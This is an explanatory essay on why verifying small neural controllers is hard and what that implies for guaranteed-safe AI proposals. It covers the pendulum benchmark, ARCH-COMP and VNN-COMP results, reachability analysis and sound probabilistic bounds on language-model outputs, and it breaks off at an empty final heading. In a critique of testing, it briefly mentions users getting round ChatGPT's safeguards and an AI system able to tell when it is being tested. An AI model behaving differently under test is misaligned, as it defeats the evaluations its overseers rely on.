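# What the difficulty of verifying small neural controllers implies for guaranteed-safe AI

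## Neural controllers, formal verification and guaranteed-safe AI

A neural controller is a small neural network that steers a physical system by turning measurements, such as an angle and a speed, into commands, such as a motor torque. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, nearly always with a computer's help, to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals, known by that name since 2024, for giving the same kind of assurance for AI systems far larger than any controller, including agents that act on their own in open settings.

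It is still hard to prove properties of small neural networks that control simple machines. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle, because the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous machines. What this implies for provable guarantees about large AI agents depends largely on which object the proof is about and what the proof assumes. A pendulum is enough to introduce the terms needed to describe both.

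### A network that balances a pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot with a ball at its upper end. It falls over if left alone, but a motor at the pivot can push it back. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and they describe it with equations for how its state changes. The pendulum's state is two numbers, the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\omega$, so its state dimension is two. A pendulum with a second link on top of the first has four state variables, and a common model of a quadrotor drone has twelve.

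Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give a version of the pendulum that serves as a standard test problem for verification tools. Its mass and length are both 0.5, friction is zero, and gravity has strength 1 (the Earth's would be 9.81). With those values the equations of motion come down to

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=2\sin\theta+8T,$$

where $T$ is the motor's torque and a dot means a rate of change. The sine makes the plant nonlinear: the effect of gravity changes with the lean, and not in proportion to it.

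A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Here it is a neural network that receives $\theta$ and $\omega$ and outputs $T$. The smallest version in *OVERT* (2021) has two hidden layers of 25 neurons each and about 750 adjustable numbers. It learned by imitating examples of the torques that a conventional optimal-control method would apply.

The network does not act continuously. Every 0.05 seconds it receives the current state and outputs a torque, and the motor holds that torque until the next update. This interval is the control step. Policy and plant together, each acting on the other step after step, form the closed loop, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as

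$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t)).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ is the plant. For the pendulum, a simple approximation of one step adds $0.05\,\omega$ to the angle $\theta$ and $0.05\,(2\sin\theta+8T)$ to the velocity $\omega$, where $T$ is the torque. Suppose the rod leans at 1.175 radians and is moving outward at 0.2 radians per second. One step later, its outward velocity is about 0.29 radians per second with no torque and about 0.09 with a torque of −0.5. The network then receives this new state, outputs another torque, and so on.

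In the test problem, the rod starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright (57 to 67 degrees), with a velocity between 0 and 0.2. From half a second to one second after the start, its angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian. The network therefore has ten control steps to bring the rod back under one radian, and must then hold it there without pushing it past upright. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) sets nearly the same task but allows starting angles up to 1.2 radians, and a proof for the narrower range does not cover starts between 1.175 and 1.2.

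Safety also depends on the control step. Sasaki and colleagues report that when the same network updates its torque continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, a rod that starts in the upper corner of the starting range fails to get under one radian in time. Safety here is a property of the whole control loop, so it can't be settled by open-loop verification, which proves things about the network without the plant. Such a proof could show, for instance, that the torque never exceeds some limit for any angle in a given range, but not that the rod stays up.

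### What a proof adds to testing

The obvious way to check the pendulum is to simulate it from many starting states and see whether it ever leaves the permitted range. This finds a lot of bugs, but the starting range contains infinitely many states, so any finite sample leaves gaps. The number of simulations needed to narrow those gaps grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has ten thousand points for the pendulum, a hundred million for a plant with four state variables, and $10^{24}$ for the quadrotor.

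In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) show that these gaps can hide failures. They studied a different pendulum problem, a common exercise in reinforcement learning where the best possible score is zero, and compared a deep network with a one-line formula from earlier work that does the same job. Over 100 trial runs in the simulator used for training, the network averaged −149 and the formula −150. When they changed the numerical rule that steps the equations forward in time, the network averaged −138 and the formula −703. They proved that under the new rule the formula has a periodic orbit, a motion that repeats forever and never settles upright. They also proved that another formula, which they had fitted themselves, has such an orbit in the simulator in which it was tuned.

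Their evidence is strongest against formulas. For the deep network on the pendulum, they found no stable orbit of this kind, although they found starting states that scored far below the network's average. Still, both controllers would have passed a comparison of average scores. Only a search for bad runs, with a proof that the runs were real, showed the difference between them.

A proof of safety has to cover every starting state, so the usual method works with sets of states instead of single states. It takes the whole starting range, computes a set containing every state the loop could be in one step later, and repeats. The states the loop can actually get to form the reachable set. Computing this set exactly is rarely possible, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. For example, if the reachable set is a slanted shape, a box drawn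 around it also includes corners that no run visits.

If the over-approximation stays inside the permitted range, then so does every real run, and the proof is complete. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. However, it often fails to reach an answer about a system that is safe.

A verification tool has three possible outputs. "Verified" means that the proof went through. "Falsified" means that the tool found a starting state from which the system breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means that the over-approximation extends beyond the permitted range, but the tool hasn't found a real run that does. The system may actually be able to leave the permitted range, or the excess may consist only of states that the over-approximation includes but the system can't reach. Li and colleagues' tool then splits the range of starting states into smaller pieces, which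 allow tighter bounds, and tries each one again until it can verify or falsify the requirement or runs out of time.

CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, combines testing with proof. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with sets, because ordinary simulation is not sound. Simulation rounds its numbers, so a narrow violation could be an artefact of the rounding. If CORA finds no violation, it attempts the proof.

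All of this depends on the equations used to model the system. The test pendulum has no friction, so a proof about it doesn't strictly apply to a real pendulum unless the equations allow for the difference. One way to allow for it is to add a bounded disturbance to each step, as Akinwande and colleagues do in their general definition, and require the system to stay safe for every disturbance within the bound.

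### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term guaranteed-safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They criticize how developers check large AI systems, using the pendulum argument on a larger scale. Testers can miss serious failures. They note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on the assumption that conditions of use will resemble those of the test, which is unreliable for a system that people will attack on purpose or that might be able to tell when it is being tested.

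"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that produces or checks the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

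Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, whereas people mostly care about outcomes. This is the same distinction as the one between open-loop and closed-loop verification. One can verify a torque limit from the controller alone, but verifying that the rod doesn't fall also requires a model of the plant.

The definition comes with three conditions. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, which can be an absolute proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or some weaker guarantees that tighten with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, if feasible by conservative over-approximation. This last condition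 is demanding, although for the pendulum it only requires modeling two variables over one second.

The formal version uses a policy $\pi$, a world model $m$, a specification $\varphi$ and a verifier $V$. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. The specification assigns a number $\varphi(\pi,m)$ between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range declared permissible beforehand.

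Seventeen people signed the paper. David "davidad" Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford, led the drafting. The other core authors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. Clark Barrett of Stanford, a contributing author, also co-wrote *Closing the Loop* with two others, so at least one contributor to the framework knew about the trouble with small controllers. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple credit the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park with showing them how similar their separate agendas were.

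The paper's central examples are seven of these earlier agendas. Szegedy (2020) proposed having machines translate the mathematical literature into formal language and learn to prove theorems from it. Seshia and colleagues (2022) set out principles for verifying systems that contain learned parts. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted software and hardware that provably comply with their specifications, down to the physics of the chips. Bengio (2024) proposed inferring a distribution of theories about the world from data, whereas most machine learning would settle on one. The others are Jeannette Wing's agenda on trustworthy AI (2021), Russell's on provably beneficial AI (2022) and Dalrymple's own (2024). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area and cited the 2024 paper for it.

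### From the pendulum to an agent with a bank account

All three components already exist for the pendulum. The world model is the equations of motion. The specification is the permitted range of angles, along with the times and starting states for which it must hold. The verifier is a tool such as CORA.

Another example is an AI agent, a large language model with software around it, that handles a person's email and can make payments from their bank account. Its policy is easy to identify. It maps everything the agent has received so far, including messages, balances and the results of earlier actions, to the next action. As with the pendulum, the loop is closed, because each email or payment the agent sends affects what it receives next. Each action corresponds to one control step.

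The first difficulty is defining the state. Two numbers determine the pendulum's next step. For the agent, the state would have to include whatever determines the consequences of an email, such as what the recipient already believes, how much they trust the sender, and whom they will forward it to. There is no agreed list of such variables, let alone equations for them.

The account is easy to model because it follows exact rules, and a little arithmetic gives the balance after any payment. People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write a sufficiently accurate model by hand when a system deals directly with human users or the world economy, and they look to machine learning to help supply one. For human behaviour, they also suggest that the model give a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against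 all of them. This is over-approximation again, and it has the same drawback. If the set of possible reactions to an email includes the recipient emptying their own savings, the verifier cannot prove that the email is safe, even if it is harmless.

Some requirements on an agent can be stated as precisely as a range of angles. For example, it should pay out no more than 200 pounds a day, and only to accounts on a list. An agent could follow both rules and still forward a confidential letter to the wrong person or talk the account's owner into a bad loan. The owner wants the agent to do no harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague predicate with disputed edge cases. A formal definition would also rely more heavily on the world model, because whether advice hurts someone depends on many facts about their situation.

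Sasaki and colleagues note that unsolved problems still keep verification methods from working on the very large networks used in many real applications, even when the network is verified in isolation. The framework offers a way around this by allowing the verifier to check a system's output instead of the system itself. The verifier would check each torque before the pendulum's motor applies it, and each payment or email before the agent sends it. The proof would then not have to cover the large network, but it would still have to account for the person who reads the email.

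## What can be proved about small neural controllers, and what limits it

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition gives a good picture of what verification tools can prove about neural controllers. Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on twelve test problems on the same hardware. The problems range from cruise control for a car to a quadrotor, and they include the pendulum. All the networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

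For ten of the twelve problems, at least one tool either proved the requirement or found a real violation without shrinking the starting range. Spacecraft docking is still unsolved. For CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, the only proof covers a small part of the starting range.

These outcomes are essentially the same as those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covers five tools on the same twelve problems. The main change since then is speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its core libraries, and its time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

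The table gives the 2026 results for seven cases. A time means the tool completed a proof. The table leaves out immrax, which treats the network as acting continuously and so solves slightly different problems.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, looser requirement | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
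| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller start | unknown | no result |

CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry appears in the results under the name "Balancing", which is probably the same problem.

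### Where the tools succeed and fail

The docking problem looks easy on paper. A small spacecraft approaches a passive one, and its state consists of two position coordinates, $s_x$ and $s_y$, and two velocities, $v_x$ and $v_y$. The plant is linear. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For 40 seconds the craft must obey a speed limit that loosens with distance:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\;\le\;0.2+2n\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2},\qquad n=0.001027.$$

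CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set it computed around them grew so fast that it could prove nothing.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear requirement of its kind in the competition, but the narrow margin at the start may also contribute. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which left the limit just as nonlinear but widened the margin. In the worst corner of the full starting range, the craft moves at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that is off by 2% already violates the requirement at the start. Halving the velocities makes the margin in that corner about 28 times larger.

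In CartPole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds. It must bring the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity within 0.001 of their targets by the eighth second and keep them there until the tenth. CORA proved this only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original volume of starting states.

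The quadrotor has twelve state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay in that range. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, about a third of the time it ran on the docking problem without success, so the number of state variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting box 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that have a range of starting values (the other six start at exactly zero), so its proof covers a trillionth of the intended volume.

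Showing that a controller is unsafe usually takes much less work than proving it safe. The airplane problem also has twelve state variables, and its network has the most inputs in the competition. JuliaReach started one run from the highest value of every variable, and the airplane broke the requirement within seven control steps. All three tools in the table settled this problem in under seven seconds.

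In an aircraft problem called VerticalCAS, a network advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot can respond with any of up to three accelerations. The safety requirement covers every sequence of responses over ten steps, of which there can be up to 59,049. The organizers let tools that couldn't handle this efficiently consider only one response per step, either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety only for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation when the pilot always chooses the worst one.

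### Reachability analysis, one step at a time

The tools rely on reachability analysis. At every control step, the simplest form of this analysis bounds the network's possible outputs for the current set of states, then bounds the states the plant can reach under those outputs.

In the pendulum example, suppose the angle $\theta$ starts between 1.0 and 1.175 and the velocity $\omega$ between 0 and 0.2. If the tool computes that the network's torque $T$ for these states lies between −0.6 and −0.4, the one-step approximation from earlier puts the new angle, $\theta+0.05\,\omega$, between 1.0 and 1.185, and the new velocity, $\omega+0.05\,(2\sin\theta+8T)$, between about −0.156 and 0.132. These two ranges form a box, and the tool starts the next step from that box. After twenty steps, the chain of boxes contains every possible run. If every box from the tenth onwards keeps the angle between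 0 and 1, the requirement holds at those steps. A full proof also has to cover the motion between updates, so the tools enclose the solution of the plant's equations over each whole interval.

In this one step, the width of the velocity range grew from 0.2 to 0.288. Part of that growth is an artifact of using a box. The upper end, 0.132, combines the largest lean and the fastest outward motion with the weakest torque. A network that has learned the task will tend to push back harder in that state than in others, so the combination may never occur. The box still includes it, because separate ranges for angle, velocity and torque leave out which torque goes with which state.

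Bounding the network causes a second kind of excess. Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, which sum their weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and output $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ can only lie between 1 and 3, the neuron outputs it unchanged, and the tool loses no precision. If $z$ can lie between −1 and 3, the neuron's graph has a kink inside the range. The tool then encloses the graph between straight lines, for example zero below and $0.75(z+1)$ above. At $z=0$ the real output is 0, but the enclosure allows anything up to 0.75. With a wider set of states, more neurons have a kink in their range, and the bound on the torque gets looser.

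### How the error builds up

A plant with one state variable shows how bad this can get. Let the next state be $x'=x+u$ and the controller output be $u=-0.5x$, so that each step halves $x$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within a millionth of zero after twenty.

The same calculation can be done by tracking the ranges of $x$ and $u$ separately. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at each step, although the true range shrinks by half. After twenty steps the computed range is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as wide as at the start. The calculation is sound, but its range is too wide to prove anything useful about the controller, even though the controller works perfectly.

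Current tools avoid this particular failure by keeping $x$ as a symbol. They describe each set with formulas in a few shared variables, so that $x$ and $-0.5x$ combine to $0.5x$ before they compute any bounds. CORA uses polynomials as its formulas. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network's output and inserts them into a polynomial description of the plant's motion.

What remains is mainly the error from everything that isn't linear, such as the kinks and curves in the network and the sines and products in the plant. There is also some error from simplifying the formulas when they get too long. For a smooth curve, the largest gap between the curve and a good straight-line approximation grows with the square of the range's width. A toy model of the width $w$ of the computed set is therefore

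$$w_{t+1}=0.5\,w_t+w_t^2,$$

where the first term is the real halving and the second is the approximation error. Starting from a width of 0.4, the next values are 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and the set keeps shrinking. Starting from 0.6, they are 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97, and after eight steps the width is almost 7,000. The controller is equally good in both cases. The second set simply starts out wide enough for the error to outrun the halving.

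Real tools and plants are more complicated, but several of the 2026 results fit this pattern. JuliaReach could handle the quadrotor and the docking problem only from smaller starting sets, and the same was true of CORA on CartPole. On the docking problem, CORA's computed set grew rapidly while the simulated trajectories did not spread out in the same way, which looks like the second case.

The number of steps matters too, because errors compound. If, for illustration, a computed set grew by a factor of 1.1 at every step, it would be 117 times as wide after the quadrotor's 50 steps and about $5\times10^{20}$ times as wide after CartPole's 500. CORA must have kept growth far below that rate to prove anything about CartPole. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on that problem because of its high frequency of control steps.

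*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, a tool from an earlier edition of the competition, made by a company in Vienna. GoTube solves a series of optimization problems to find a tube around all runs from a ball of starting states. Its developers say that errors don't accumulate from step to step, so it can handle larger starting sets and longer runs, and they give CartPole as an example. However, the tube contains all the runs only with a chosen level of statistical confidence, and higher confidence takes more computing time. This guarantee is weaker than a sound proof, but it seems to fit the loosest kind of assurance that Dalrymple and colleagues would accept from a verifier, one that tightens with more computation.

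### Why splitting doesn't scale

The usual remedy is to split the starting set into smaller pieces, as Li and colleagues' tool does. If the error grows with the square of the width, halving a piece's width cuts its error to a quarter. In the toy model, splitting the set of width 0.6 into two pieces of width 0.3 is enough to make both shrink.

Cutting each of $d$ variables into $k$ parts gives $k^d$ pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of simulations does in testing. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut three of the six uncertain variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and left the other two whole. The run covered 1,024 pieces in 3,466 seconds, an average of 3.4 seconds per piece. Cutting all six variables into eight parts each would give 262,144 pieces and take about ten days at that rate. If all twelve state variables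 had a range of starting values, the same cut would take more than 7,000 years.

Tools can reduce this computation by splitting only the variables that matter most. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach 72, with more cuts along some variables than others. Someone still has to identify those variables, and the approach doesn't help if most variables matter. Better representations of sets may help more than finer cuts. For example, CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, and both methods are sound.

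### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

The two versions of the navigation problem differ only in how the network was trained. In both, the same robot must drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds, and the network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to how it does in individual states. For the second network, the trainers instead adjusted the weights according to how the network did across a small set of states around each one. This favours networks whose outputs vary little when their inputs vary slightly, which also keeps reachable sets small. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640, and JuliaReach, which couldn't verify the first network, verified the second in 7.6 seconds.

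Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing what it does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReluSplitter, a program that produces difficult test cases by converting a network into one that computes the same function but has more neurons whose range of inputs includes a kink. So part of the difficulty comes from how a network represents its function, which developers who control the training can partly control.

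Training networks to be provably robust may make them perform worse. Ladner and colleagues list two networks of the same design, both trained for provable robustness on a standard task of sorting small images into ten classes. The network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly. The one trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35% of the images. Both navigation controllers met their requirement, so they show no such loss, but steering around one obstacle is a much simpler task.

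### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

People often explain the difficulty of verification with a theorem. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether some input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. A problem is NP-complete if one can check a proposed solution quickly and every other problem with that property can be translated into it. No known method solves all cases of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

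One can see where the hardness comes from by building a logic puzzle out of neurons. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\;c-a-b)$$

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which a second output then rules out. Asking whether the network can produce the forbidden output is now the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

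Ladner and colleagues include a hundred networks of this type to test verifiers for bugs. Edoardo Manino built them from logic puzzles that he generated with known answers. The largest puzzles, with 100 variables and 500 clauses, need a network with one hidden layer of 700 neurons. That is within the size range of the ARCH-COMP controllers, so a small network can in principle be as hard to verify as a large logic puzzle is to solve.

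However, the theorem is about the worst case, and networks that have learned a practical task may be far from it. ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons per network. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, and a method that tried them one by one would never finish. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Originally, runs on some of the same questions took days or never finished. Good bounds on the neurons' values show that many neurons can't switch within the range of inputs being checked, which removes most of the combinations.

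The theorem also doesn't rule out fast methods that sometimes return "unknown", as over-approximation does in the table above. In a closed loop, errors from one step also feed into the next, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even a verifier that handled ReLU networks instantly and exactly would have to approximate the sine in the pendulum's dynamics at every step.

One asymmetry in the theorem does appear in practice. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check that input by running the network, but a proof that no bad input exists may be enormously long. This is why the airplane controller's failure took only seconds to establish, although its plant is as large as the quadrotor's.

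### Much larger networks, without a plant

Open-loop verification works at a much larger scale. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report covers 3,618 questions about 553 networks, the largest of which is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 questions in at most 100 seconds each. The tool's developers set these 200 questions themselves and left out any that a simpler method could already prove.

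CROWN-Reach extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops and uses much of the same method. It needed almost an hour for a quadrotor controller with fewer than ten thousand parameters. Image verification is easier in two respects. Each proof covers only tiny changes to the pixels of a single image, so the input set is very small in every direction, and the proof doesn't apply to other images. The network also runs only once. In a closed loop, fifty control steps amount to fifty copies of the controller in a row, with the plant's equations between them, and the result has to hold for the whole range of starting states.

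The open-loop results also give reason for caution about the verifiers themselves. In the main track, the judges counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, both well-established tools, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The judges can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input. They have no such check for a claimed proof, and generally notice a wrong one only if another tool finds a counterexample. The verifier's code is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't establish. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

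Developers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The results list no incorrect answers for it. It outscored tools that research groups have developed for years, which suggests that verifiers may now improve faster than before and makes independent checking more important.

### The test problems are not an upper limit

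The thousand-neuron maximum in ARCH-COMP reflects the problems that the organizers chose. No tool was tested on a larger network there, so the maximum doesn't establish the limit of what anyone can verify. The set of twelve problems has stayed the same since 2024, partly so that people can track progress from year to year. Participation is also voluntary. GoTube entered in 2024 but not in the next two years, and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, dropped out after 2025. Sasaki and colleagues ask for larger networks and richer plants in future editions.

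The design of CROWN-Reach also suggests that network size may not be the tightest limit. It bounds the network on graphics processors, a step its developers say scales to very large networks, but it runs the plant calculations on ordinary processors. The two unsolved cases in ARCH-COMP suggest the same, since their difficulty seems to come from long runs, wide starting sets and thin margins at least as much as from the number of neurons.

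Another way to avoid step-by-step reachability is to find a certificate, a function whose properties at every state imply safety for all time, so that the verifier only needs to check one step ahead. It is also possible to replace the large network with a simpler approximation. Ladner and colleagues describe a test problem of this kind, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Ali ArjomandBigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook approximate the controller with a collection of linear formulas, each valid in one region, plus a margin of error. An open-loop verifier then checks that the network's output always stays within the margin. If it does, the closed-loop proof can use the formulas and margin without analyzing the network again.

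This moves most of the work to open-loop verification, where the tools are strongest, but it requires a substitute for the camera, because no one has equations for every image a taxiway might produce. The test problem uses a second neural network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading and from two numbers that represent everything else that might vary in the scene. The verifier covers all values of those two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, and it treats the generator and the controller as one network with about 203,000 parameters. A proof about this system covers only the images the generator can produce, and it can't establish whether a real camera would ever produce a different one, for example on a wet morning.

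## Whether the difficulty carries over to large AI agents

CORA could not prove that a network of 512 neurons docks a spacecraft safely, so a proof about an agent with billions of parameters may look hopeless. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A safety guarantee for an AI agent requires verifying its policy.
2. Verification already fails on some small policies, even when engineers have exact equations for the plant.
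3. Large agents are worse in every respect that makes verification hard. The network is bigger, the inputs vary more, the agent acts for longer, nobody has equations for its surroundings, and the requirements are vaguer.
4. So safety guarantees for large agents are out of reach.

The second premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Changing only the training method made the navigation controller far easier to verify, so the failures don't show that verification must fail for every larger system. The argument therefore depends on whether large agents are worse in all five respects, and on whether a guarantee has to be about the policy.

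### Network size

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. All the responses a model could give to one prompt therefore form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 32 tokens, the tree contains $10^{160}$ possible responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of this tree does not depend on the model's number of parameters.

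Nobody can search the whole tree, but most of the probability may be concentrated in a small part of it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that always works on the most probable text it hasn't yet resolved. If the text is unfinished, the verifier runs the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the text is a complete response, the verifier passes it to an oracle, a fixed program that labels it acceptable or unacceptable.

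Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.7 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.2. The remaining 0.1 belongs to responses it hasn't reached, so the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. This bound is sound rather than statistical, and it gets tighter the longer BEAVER runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed computer code and the oracle checked it for known security flaws. BEAVER could run the network up to 2,500 times on each of 300 prompts. It reached this limit before achieving the required precision on 35 prompts for the smallest model, 5 for the largest, and 49 for a model with 14 billion parameters, the most of the five. Each run of a larger network takes more computation, and the largest model needed two graphics processors instead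 of one, but its search didn't need more runs. The number of runs needed depends on how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses.

BEAVER can do this because it runs the network and never reasons about its neurons. A single prompt is a single input, so no neuron has a range of inputs that includes a kink. However, a bound for one prompt covers no other prompt. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a former maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That seems right for proofs about the weights over a wide range of inputs, but it doesn't rule out bounds like BEAVER's.

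Another way to avoid verifying a large network is to replace it with code that can be verified. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that studies a trained network and writes Python code for the algorithm the network has learned. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code correctly adds numbers of any length. He calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the code instead of the network.

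### Long outputs and long conversations

The responses in the BEAVER experiments were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, about a sentence or two. To see why, suppose a model always gives its most probable next token a probability of 0.9. The most probable response of 32 tokens then has a probability of $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%. After 66 tokens, even the most probable text has a probability below 0.001, the level at which BEAVER stopped searching on the code task. For a longer response, BEAVER would stop with almost everything unresolved. An email can be several hundred tokens long. Wadhwa and colleagues list this problem with longer responses among the method's limitations.

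Models that write out their reasoning before they answer produce even longer text. For these models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each prompt and computed a sound bound only for the short answer that followed each one. Their results on the code task show that reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER proved that the final answer would fail it more than 10% of the time in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another.

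Repeated interaction has the same effect as length. If each turn of a conversation is safe with probability at least $p$, the simplest bound for $k$ turns is $p^k$. For a system that is 99% safe per turn, this bound falls to 37% after a hundred turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve the bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin changes between turns.

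Dalrymple and colleagues use nearly the same formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. This decline is the probabilistic counterpart of the growth in the computed sets at every control step, so the difficulty with long runs does carry over.

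One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited time and then shut it down, or switch it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. This shortens the period a proof has to cover. The approach suits a machine that has a safe resting state, but it helps less with an agent that sends email, because an email's consequences continue after the agent stops.

### What three million trials would buy

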